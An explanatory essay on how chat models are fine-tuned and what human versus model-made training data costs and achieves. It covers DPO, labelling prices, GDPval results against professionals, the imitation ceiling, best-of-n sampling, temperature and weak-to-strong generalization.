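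$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{p(\text{chosen})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log \frac{p(\text{rejected})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and *p* with the subscript "ref" is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made when DPO began. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the loss discourages moving away from that copy. At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

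If training makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times less probable without changing the probability of the chosen answer, Δ rises to 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only when the given answer becomes more probable.

Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise the role of the frozen copy. If the copy rarely reasons in steps, the loss discourages the model from doing so, whereas a copy that has had some SFT already writes in roughly the right form. Consistent with this, their mathematics results improved slightly when they lowered β, which lets the model move further from the copy.

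The way the pairs were made may be part of the problem. In mathematics, both answers in each pair came from a Llama model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 examples, so a model that had only been pretrained was learning from answers quite unlike its own. Not every method needs to start from written answers, either. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a far larger model, started without any. The cold-start result is therefore strongest for small models and offline DPO, where it gives a practical reason to buy some demonstrations even if comparisons produce most of the improvement.

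### Paying people or paying for a model's judgment

A developer can also pay a model to write and judge the answers. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, at GPT-4's list price, a model's label for a pair of summaries would cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The $0.06 covers judging each pair twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. *HRLAIF*, a 2024 paper, reports that having three people judge one pair cost 6.3 yuan, while a model labelled nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan.

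The cheapest labels could be poor. In *HRLAIF*, the basic method chose the right answer in only 56% of mathematics pairs, hardly better than guessing. A multi-stage method raised accuracy to 80% and cost ¥0.03 more per prompt.

Prices have since fallen further. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid 8.3 cents for each human label on whether a TikTok comment was hate speech, and about a tenth of a cent for each label from GPT-5.2. Labeling a single comment is quicker than comparing two long answers.

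Banerjee and colleagues calculated the cost of synthetic comparisons, including the conversations. An open model with 8 billion parameters wrote each conversation and two possible final replies. A larger open model, Qwen3 32B, then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Each labeled pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries.

Nearly all of this money went on judging. For the helpfulness data, generating the synthetic conversations cost $15.56 and judging the pairs cost $1,052.67. Even a single vote per pair would have cost about twice as much as generating the conversation and both replies, partly because the judge was a larger model with a higher price per token. With human annotators, writing long chat answers probably costs more than judging them.

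The researchers then spent equal sums on human and synthetic data. For each budget, they trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the chosen answers for SFT and the pairs for DPO. At their assumed price of $1.30 per human comparison, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness, and $1,000 bought 769 or about 98,000.

The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget up to $1,000. Models trained on it made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars. More data after that helped little and sometimes did harm. Olmo 3 at its best won 88% of its helpfulness comparisons against reference answers, but it won 79% after $1,000 of training data. Over the same range, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that models can learn only a limited amount from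 a single small generator and a single judge, however many pairs a developer buys.

Results with human data improved more slowly but kept improving. The researchers also tested a budget of $13,000, which bought 10,000 human comparisons. At that budget, training on the human comparisons in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data did not catch up for any of them. The Llama model won 59% of the time with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

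Small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen2.5 won 41% of the summarisation comparisons before any training and only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It returned to its starting level only after about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800 at the assumed price. Budgets of up to $1,000 bought fewer than 1,000 human examples, the range where Raghavendra and colleagues had found that SFT alone worked best. The two-stage training may therefore have made the small human datasets look worse than SFT alone would have.

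The assumed price per comparison matters too. Banerjee and colleagues varied it from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same trends, but counting Anthropic's comparisons one by one could bring it below $0.40. At $0.40, the 10,000 human comparisons would cost $4,000, still several times as much as the synthetic data. The gap on summarisation would remain because it depends on how many pairs the models saw, not on what the pairs cost.

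Human data also varied greatly in quality. One dataset inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful than they were without it. The researchers suspect that Reddit scores depend on humour and visibility as well as usefulness. HelpSteer3, for which annotators had compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, worked much better. Paying people therefore doesn't guarantee a useful signal, and human data bought at the same price can differ greatly in quality.

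The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because another model, gpt-oss-20b, decided which answers won, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that produced the synthetic data. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers between 66% and 78% of the time, while the two agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summaries. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the sample was small. The trained models were also small, and again the researchers fixed all the data before DPO began. A stronger generator might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve, and a larger model might gain more from human judgments.

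Human evaluations also suggest that model-made comparisons can work well. Lee and colleagues had people compare summaries from two models, one trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons and the other on model-made ones. The judges preferred each about half the time, and the two were also about equal on helpful dialogue.

Simply combining human and model-made data brought little or no benefit in either study. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of labels, and the resulting summaries were no better than those from human labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two sources in several ways, always spending at least 95% on human data because synthetic pairs are so cheap. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better source used alone.

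A developer may get more from human judgments by choosing carefully which pairs people see. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a general model label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and checked where the reward model's predictions contradicted them. They reversed the labels that were contradicted most strongly, sent the uncertain pairs to people, and kept the labels that seemed safe. They then repeated the process with a new reward model. On Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summaries, they matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work.

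At $1.30 a comparison, leaving the easy pairs to a general model would cut the human bill for 10,000 pairs from $13,000 to between $780 and $910, plus the much smaller cost of the model's labels. If the model misunderstands the task, its errors could go unnoticed because nobody reviews most of those pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a small sample of them first.

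## Can people still write better answers than the model does?

Once a model can answer questions, paying for a demonstration makes sense mainly if the annotator writes a better answer than the model would. Whether annotators can do this depends on who they are and how much time they have. In tests that OpenAI and Meta ran between 2020 and 2023, models matched or beat short texts by Reddit users and paid annotators. In 2025, experienced professionals who spent most of a working day on a task still beat the best model slightly more than half the time. According to its developer, the best model in April 2026 matched or beat such professionals on about 85% of tasks.

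### Summaries by Reddit users

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate the users' summaries, then trained some of them further with RLHF. Annotators read each post and chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written.

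Annotators preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the users. A larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better than either. The RLHF models tended to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, so the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment lowered the models' scores by about five percentage points, but annotators still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time. They also gave the top mark on a seven-point scale to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the users' own.

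In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He will be cycling to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. He summarizes it as a first date after three years in a relationship, so a stranger could think he had just come out of a relationship. The model's summary includes the first ever date, the next day, the cycling and the question of what to do and bring.

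The man was not trying to write an exemplary summary. He added a line to his own post for free, without seeing the criteria that annotators would later apply to it. Stiennon and colleagues had no comparison with careful paid writers. They considered collecting as many high-quality demonstrations as they could have with the effort spent on comparisons, but could not because the project had already taken thousands of hours of annotators' time.

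Human-written summaries of news articles set an even lower standard. Stiennon and colleagues also used a popular collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries were originally bullet points. Their annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Beating these summaries is therefore weak evidence that a model writes better than a person trying to write a good one.

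A model trained to follow instructions does not necessarily summarise better than people either. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports another test against human-written summaries, in which judges preferred GPT-3's summaries 19% of the time and InstructGPT's 35%. A model fine-tuned on summaries that had been improved using 100 pieces of written human feedback reached 51%, give or take five points, which is about level with the human writers.

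### Annotators with the same web browser

In OpenAI's WebGPT project, people and models both answered questions by searching the web and quoting the pages they found. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The human annotators used a more convenient version of the model's browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 of these human demonstrations and trained models to imitate them. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates several answers and the one a reward model scores highest is kept.

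This comparison was fairer than the one on summaries. The annotators who wrote answers and those who judged them had instructions that stressed nearly the same qualities: relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. The human and model answers both included references, so judges could check the facts without doing their own research. The largest model, which had 175 billion parameters and chose the best of 64 attempts, beat the human answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

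Judges preferred the same model's answer to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues trust this figure less. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. People also go there for original explanations, while the judges had only minimal instructions about what to look for. The researchers removed the model's references, but judges could still have recognized its answers because their style differed from a Reddit user's.

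The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores, makes it easier to compare these results. If judges prefer A to B a proportion *p* of the time, the gap between their scores is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Judges preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's annotators 56% of the time, and to those of Reddit users 69% of the time. In log-odds, these are leads of 0.24 and 0.80, so the model's lead over Reddit users looked more than three times as large, although different people judged the two comparisons under different instructions.

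The 56% also depended on giving the model 64 attempts while each annotator had one. Nakano and colleagues compared the best-of-64 answers with single answers from the same imitation-trained model, and judges preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. In log-odds, that is a lead of 0.75, compared with a lead of 0.24 over the annotators. If the scores are consistent across the two tests, the model's single answers would have trailed the annotators' by 0.51, and judges would have preferred them only about 37% of the time.

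A developer may not care that the comparison was uneven, since 64 attempts by a model cost far less than 64 answers by different people. But the result doesn't show that the model's typical answer was better than an annotator's. Annotators might also have done better if they had written several answers and submitted the best one.

The model's lead over people did not extend to every kind of question. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed around common misconceptions, its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. It sometimes relied on unreliable web pages, and it usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

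### Llama 2's annotators

Meta's check on its own annotators, which prompted its move towards comparisons, is weaker evidence than OpenAI's tests. Meta had found that training on data from different annotation companies could give markedly different results, so it checked the data it had bought. Its researchers compared the annotators' answers on 180 examples with samples from the model they had fine-tuned on such answers. Touvron and colleagues based their cautious published verdict on this comparison.

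This was a small internal inspection, and Meta published no scores from it, so outsiders can't tell how often the model won, by how much, or on what kinds of prompt. With 180 pairs, a true preference of 50% could easily show up as anything from 43% to 57%, so the sample was too small to reliably detect a lead like WebGPT's.

Scialom told Latent Space a year later that the model usually won. If he was recalling the same check, his claim is stronger than the published one. He said he first suspected the annotators had done poor work, but decided after looking at the answers that the model was good. He led the work and may have seen more than the paper reports, but he was also explaining a decision that had turned out well.

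When a host suggested that models were becoming better than people at reasoning, knowledge and everything else, Scialom said he didn't know how much better they were at those, but that they were clearly superhuman at some kinds of writing. He also described asking annotators to correct the better of two programs when both were very bad. So in 2024 Meta still relied on people to write something better than the model could, at least where the model failed.

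"The average annotator" is also a poor standard of comparison because annotation companies vary, so a model can write better answers than one company's annotators but worse answers than another's. Llama 2's result comes from the annotators Meta hired and the fairly simple prompts used in the project's early months.

### Doctors answering patients

Scialom illustrated his argument with two charts, probably from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, that compared doctors' replies with those of chatbots. According to one of the podcast's hosts, the first chart showed ratings of the replies' content. The chatbots scored highly, while the doctors' scores were spread out in something like a bell curve. The difference was larger in the second chart, which showed ratings of empathy. Most of the doctors' replies were rated not empathetic or only slightly empathetic, and the chatbots' were rated at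 least empathetic.

Doctors are better qualified than general annotators, so the charts suggest that expertise alone doesn't guarantee a better answer. But the charts measure how good a written reply seemed to its raters, while Scialom went on to talk about good and bad diagnoses, and diagnosing is a different skill from writing replies. A doctor may know what is wrong and still write a curt reply because every extra sentence takes time, whereas a chatbot can add reassurance almost instantly.

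A developer needs different remedies for these two weaknesses. Paying doctors for another ten minutes might fix cold writing if they are in a hurry, but extra writing time won't help much if they have misjudged the problem.

### Human answers that a model may have written

All these comparisons assume that a person wrote the human answer. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that crowd workers were using language models for writing tasks. An answer that a developer bought as human-written may therefore be a model's answer, with or without light editing.

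Annotators paid by the piece have an obvious reason to copy answers from a chatbot, because it takes seconds. The developer then pays human rates for text it could have generated for a fraction of a cent. It also unknowingly trains its model on the output of another company's model.

This problem affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed, so their human writers had no such assistant to copy from. Meta collected its demonstrations after ChatGPT's release. There is no evidence that Meta's annotators used it, but if some did, the 180-example check partly compared one model with another. That could have made the human writers look better or worse than they were, depending on how good the copied answers were.

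### Professionals with hours and tools

None of these tests gave skilled people enough time to do their best work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in 2025, comes much closer. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, including jobs in law, nursing, finance, engineering and journalism.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI required the professionals it recruited to have at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition and promotion, and to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. It accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, and those it chose had 14 years of experience on average. Each based their tasks on work they had done, and supplied the request and the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a design drawing. A task took about seven hours on average, and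 some took weeks. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

OpenAI used 220 of the 1,320 tasks for the main evaluation. It ran each model three times on every task, and three graders from the same occupation compared each result with the professional's work, without labels showing which was which. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. Each comparison took over an hour to grade.

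The best of the seven models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right.

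The grading wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so graders who recognised a model might have favoured or penalised it. Still, the human work was much stronger than in any earlier comparison, because each professional chose a task they knew well and did it with their usual professional tools.

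At the median wages for the occupations, the professional's time cost $361 per task, nearly 150 times the illustrative price of a 175-word chat answer. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people this experienced probably charge more than the median.

### Where the professionals did better

The models did best on tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. The reverse happens with chat answers, where a short text gives a person little room to show what they know. A professional with a day to work can check figures, notice a missing document and revise the result. The models of 2025 had more trouble keeping long work consistent.

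When graders rejected work by Claude, Grok or Google's Gemini, the most common reason was that it didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply a promised file, ignored the data provided, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

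Part of the human lead was therefore easy to remove. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its files into images, look at them and correct any faults. The black squares disappeared, the share of bad PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and graders preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. Professionals who won because GPT-5's slides overlapped had not necessarily written better analyses.

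OpenAI also asked other experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. They called about 29% of its losing results bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that would have been dangerous or seriously harmful in use. About half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. In the remaining 23%, the new graders disagreed with the original ones and thought GPT-5's work was better. OpenAI regraded only the losses, and new graders would probably have reversed some of GPT-5's wins too, so this doesn't mean its true win rate was higher than reported.

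The professionals had a further advantage that the main results don't measure. A GDPval request explains in full what the client wants and where to find the information, which people at work often have to find out for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where the data was and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

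The benchmark also leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, specialised commercial software or conversations with colleagues. Experienced people may well be hardest for a model to match in these areas. But an annotator answering a chat prompt rarely has such advantages, because they usually have only the prompt to work from.

### The results in 2026

By April 2026 the professionals had lost their narrow lead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GDPval results for several recent models. These results count ties as successes, as does the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1.

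| Model | Model's work as good or better | Professional's work better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 paper) | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

Grading noise can't easily explain the gap between 2025 and 2026, but small differences between the newest models mean less. For example, the Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version's 84.9%. OpenAI produced these figures on its own benchmark, for a model it was selling. The scores also include ties, where graders saw no difference in quality, so 84.9% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 wrote something better than the professional that often.

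Even when professionals were winning most contests, it could pay to try the model first. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time a professional would need if they checked a model's attempt and did the task themselves whenever it wasn't good enough:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and won 39.0% of the time. If a professional tries GPT-5 first and does the task alone whenever it doesn't win, the average time is 360 minutes, a saving of about a tenth. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so a professional would have lost time by checking its work first. The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%.

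If the same times applied to GPT-5.5, and a tie counted as good enough, the average would fall to about 174 minutes. The professional would then do the whole task only about once in seven attempts, and would spend most of the remaining time reading the model's work. The calculation leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses, which in medicine or law could outweigh the hours saved.

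## Does a model trained to imitate people stop at their level?

In OpenAI's tests on Reddit posts, the model that had only learned to imitate the users won 43% of its comparisons with them. An exact copy of the users would have won half, and the models that beat the users had also learned from comparisons. Results like these fit a claim researchers often make, known as the imitation ceiling, that a model trained only on demonstrations cannot do better than the people who wrote them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives a strong version of this claim, saying that a model that imitates a demonstrator can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator".

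*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that human performance is not an upper bound for models, and gives two reasons. Models train on far more text than any person reads, and reinforcement learning can teach them to give helpful answers that nobody has demonstrated. The second reason does not apply to models trained only on demonstrations, because it relies on a different kind of training. Whether the first is enough for such a model to surpass people depends on what it learns by imitating them.

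### Why an exact copy is only average

Suppose many annotators answer the same question about the year of a treaty. 60% give the right year and 40% give the same wrong one. The average SFT loss over their answers has two parts:

$$\text{average } L_{\text{SFT}} = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p)$$

Here *q* is the share of writers who give each answer, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to it. The first term, the entropy of *q*, measures how much the writers disagree, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' shares, and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.67, for a model that gives the right year 60% of the time. A model that gave it 90% of the time would be more useful, but its loss would be 0.98, and further training would pull it back towards 60%.

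Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved the general result that an exact imitator of a group of writers can't be better, on average, than the best of them. The imitator is as likely to produce any given answer as a writer picked at random from the group, so the average quality of its answers is the average over all the writers. If three writers' answers average 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, the model's will average 6.7.

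The proof assumes that every writer faces the same mix of prompts, that the model learns the distribution of their answers perfectly, and that it picks each answer with the probability it has learned. Most ways to exceed the ceiling break one of these assumptions.

### Llama 2's two claims

Touvron and colleagues wrote that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that a model trained on their example answers learns this variation, including the poorly executed answers. They made a separate claim that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators".

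The training loss is lowest when the model gives poor answers as often as its demonstrations do. If 5% of the demonstrations are careless, an exact imitator gives a careless answer to about one request in 20, however good the others are.

The claim that a model is capped at its best writer's level is harder to reconcile with the proof, which shows that an exact imitator performs at the writers' average. In the example with three writers, the model averages 6.7 while the best writer averages 9, so a cap at 9 would have no effect. Meta's experience also suggests that its model was not an exact imitator. The SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own. In the safety work, Meta's early models wrote safe responses that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched entirely to RLHF there after a few thousand demonstrations. More detail doesn't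 always make an answer better, and matching the average annotator is easier than matching the best one, so these observations neither disprove nor support the cap.

### Choosing among several samples

Variation between a model's answers is a problem when users get the first one sampled, but a developer who can tell good answers from bad ones can sample several and keep the best. This is called best-of-*n* sampling, where *n* is the number of answers sampled. If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 85% of the model's single answers. The best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 96%.

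These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times as large, because an answer that scores *z* standard deviations above the mean averages only ρ*z* standard deviations above the mean in quality.

| Answers sampled | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a judge at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
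| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with answer quality picks the better of two random answers two-thirds of the time. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of the pairs in its helpfulness test set, so 0.5 is a plausible correlation for a real reward model, although annotators' choices are an imperfect measure of quality.

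Even a judge this poor can raise a model's output above that of the best writer it learned from. Suppose a developer hires 20 annotators whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the table's scale. The best of them would average about 0.93 above the group's mean. A model that copied the whole group could match that if a perfect judge picked the best of four samples, or if the poorer judge picked from about 20.

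Best-of-*n* alone doesn't change the model, so Meta fine-tuned its latest model on the answers its reward model picked, as if annotators had written them. Meta calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. Its early RLHF versions used only this method, and later versions added reinforcement learning.

Each repetition of the procedure adds a smaller gain. If a model copied the winners of a best-of-4 round exactly, a second best-of-4 round would be the same as picking the best of 16 original answers, because each of the four candidates would already have beaten three others. The total gain would be 1.77 after the second round and 2.34 after the third. The original imitator could still have produced every one of these answers, though only rarely.

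Real models can also improve or get worse in ways that exact copying leaves out. Touvron and colleagues argue that a model can try ways of writing that "even the best annotators may not chart", and that people can still judge the results. But the third RLHF version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvement, though it gave no figures.

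### Meta's evidence from its reward models

Touvron and colleagues at Meta sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, the median score stayed level while the highest kept rising, and they interpreted the widening gap as the potential gain from training on the best answer. They also charted the distribution of scores for the SFT model and successive RLHF versions. The worst answers gradually disappeared, and the whole distribution moved towards higher scores. They explain this by saying that annotators probably disagree less when they compare answers than when they write them, so the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores.

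Meta's own reward models produced all of these scores. The highest of several scores tends to rise with the number of samples, even if the reward model measures only noise, and a model trained to raise a score usually does. The charts therefore show that the procedure worked as designed, but they are weaker evidence that the answers improved as much as the scores did.

Meta had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores generally rose with their ratings. When GPT-4 compared Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's, the latest version of Llama 2 won more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than it had under Meta's reward models. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. These checks suggest that the gains were real, but none compares the final model with the annotators who wrote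 its demonstrations, so they can't show whether it did better than the best of those annotators.

### Taking the most probable answer

A developer can also do better than an exact copy without any judge, by changing how the model picks an answer. Most chat models have a setting called the temperature, τ, which reshapes the probabilities before the model samples from them:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

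At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. At lower temperatures it favours its most probable answers more strongly. The model that had learned to give the right year for the treaty 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would always give the right year, although four in ten of the writers it learned from were wrong.

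Zhang and colleagues show that this works like a majority vote among the writers. It fails when most of them make the same mistake. If 60% of the writers had given the same wrong year and the rest had given the right one, an exact imitator would be right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never right at a temperature near zero.

Best-of-*n* works better at a high temperature, because the judge needs varied answers to choose from. When Meta drew between 10 and 100 samples from its RLHF model, the best sample scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

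Zhang and colleagues tested the voting idea on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three small models on games from the website Lichess, limiting the players' ratings to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels.

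At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. They surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensible moves and blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of the blunders.

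The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just an error-prone 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. If the same is true of annotators, voting helps most when they are careless and least when they are skilled and share the same habits.

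Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect in a simulation. They invented a network of facts about fictional entities, so that GPT-2 couldn't have learned them in pretraining, and fine-tuned the model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about the entities. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. The experts' errors were random and independent, so their wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, and the right answer could be the most common one even though most experts got it wrong. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions.

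Voting also works only when answers can match. Two annotators may give the same year, but they will almost never write the same 175-word reply. At a low temperature, a chat model picks the most common next word at each step. This can remove slips and odd phrasing, but it doesn't choose the best overall plan for an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped language models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but the answers on that test are also short.

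### Writers who know different things

Even at a temperature of 1, a model can outperform all of its writers if each writes mainly about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of questions, each would be right 70% of the time. If the doctor writes all the medical demonstrations and the lawyer all the legal ones, an exact imitator will be right 90% of the time in both fields.

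This doesn't contradict the proof, because the two writers no longer face the same mix of prompts. Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas. A developer can do something similar by sending each prompt to a suitable specialist, or by letting annotators skip questions they can't answer well, much as OpenAI let its annotators skip unclear ones.

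Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might combine what different experts know. If one writer knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model that has learned both facts might be able to name the capital of the person's birth country, which neither writer could do alone. This depends on the model finding the structure the facts share instead of memorising each answer separately.

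In each of these cases, the model knows more than any one writer because it has learned from all of them. This is a weaker result than surpassing everyone's best work. Zhang and colleagues say their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Strong models with weaker teachers

Developers also use relatively few demonstrations to fine-tune models that have already learned a great deal in pretraining. Such a model may learn from the demonstrations which task to do, and then do it better than the people who wrote them.

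Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the role of the human teacher. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples, sometimes wrongly. They trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. They measured how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

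$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's answers 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the first student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the second student. A student that imitated the teacher exactly would recover none of it.

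Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, a GPT-4 model taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles the results were mixed, and close to zero for the weakest teachers. On reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

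Burns and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that the student model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and the labels show it which task to do. They also point out a weakness in the comparison with human teachers. The models were pretrained on text by people who could do these tasks well, so the skills were probably easier to bring out than skills no person has would be.

The researchers note that a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, errors included, and recover nothing. They saw signs of this in ordinary training, where a student with a much weaker teacher often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment, which the researchers could identify only by checking against correct answers, would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5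 on reward modelling. Changing the loss to reward the student for trusting its own confident predictions worked better on the language tasks. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Later theoretical work also suggests that it helps to stop short of perfect imitation. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple neural network learning from an even simpler one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's wrong labels early in training, but too much training could undo some of the benefit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations for how a student can outperform its teacher: the student has more capacity, it trains under stronger constraints, or it stops before absorbing the teacher's errors. The last two are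 ways of preventing the student from copying its teacher exactly.

The gains are not dependable, however. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student often did worse than its teacher when the test data differed from the training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct answers. Recent theory attributes this gap partly to systematic errors that students inherit, which are harder to overcome than scattered mistakes, much as a majority vote can correct scattered mistakes but not ones most voters share.

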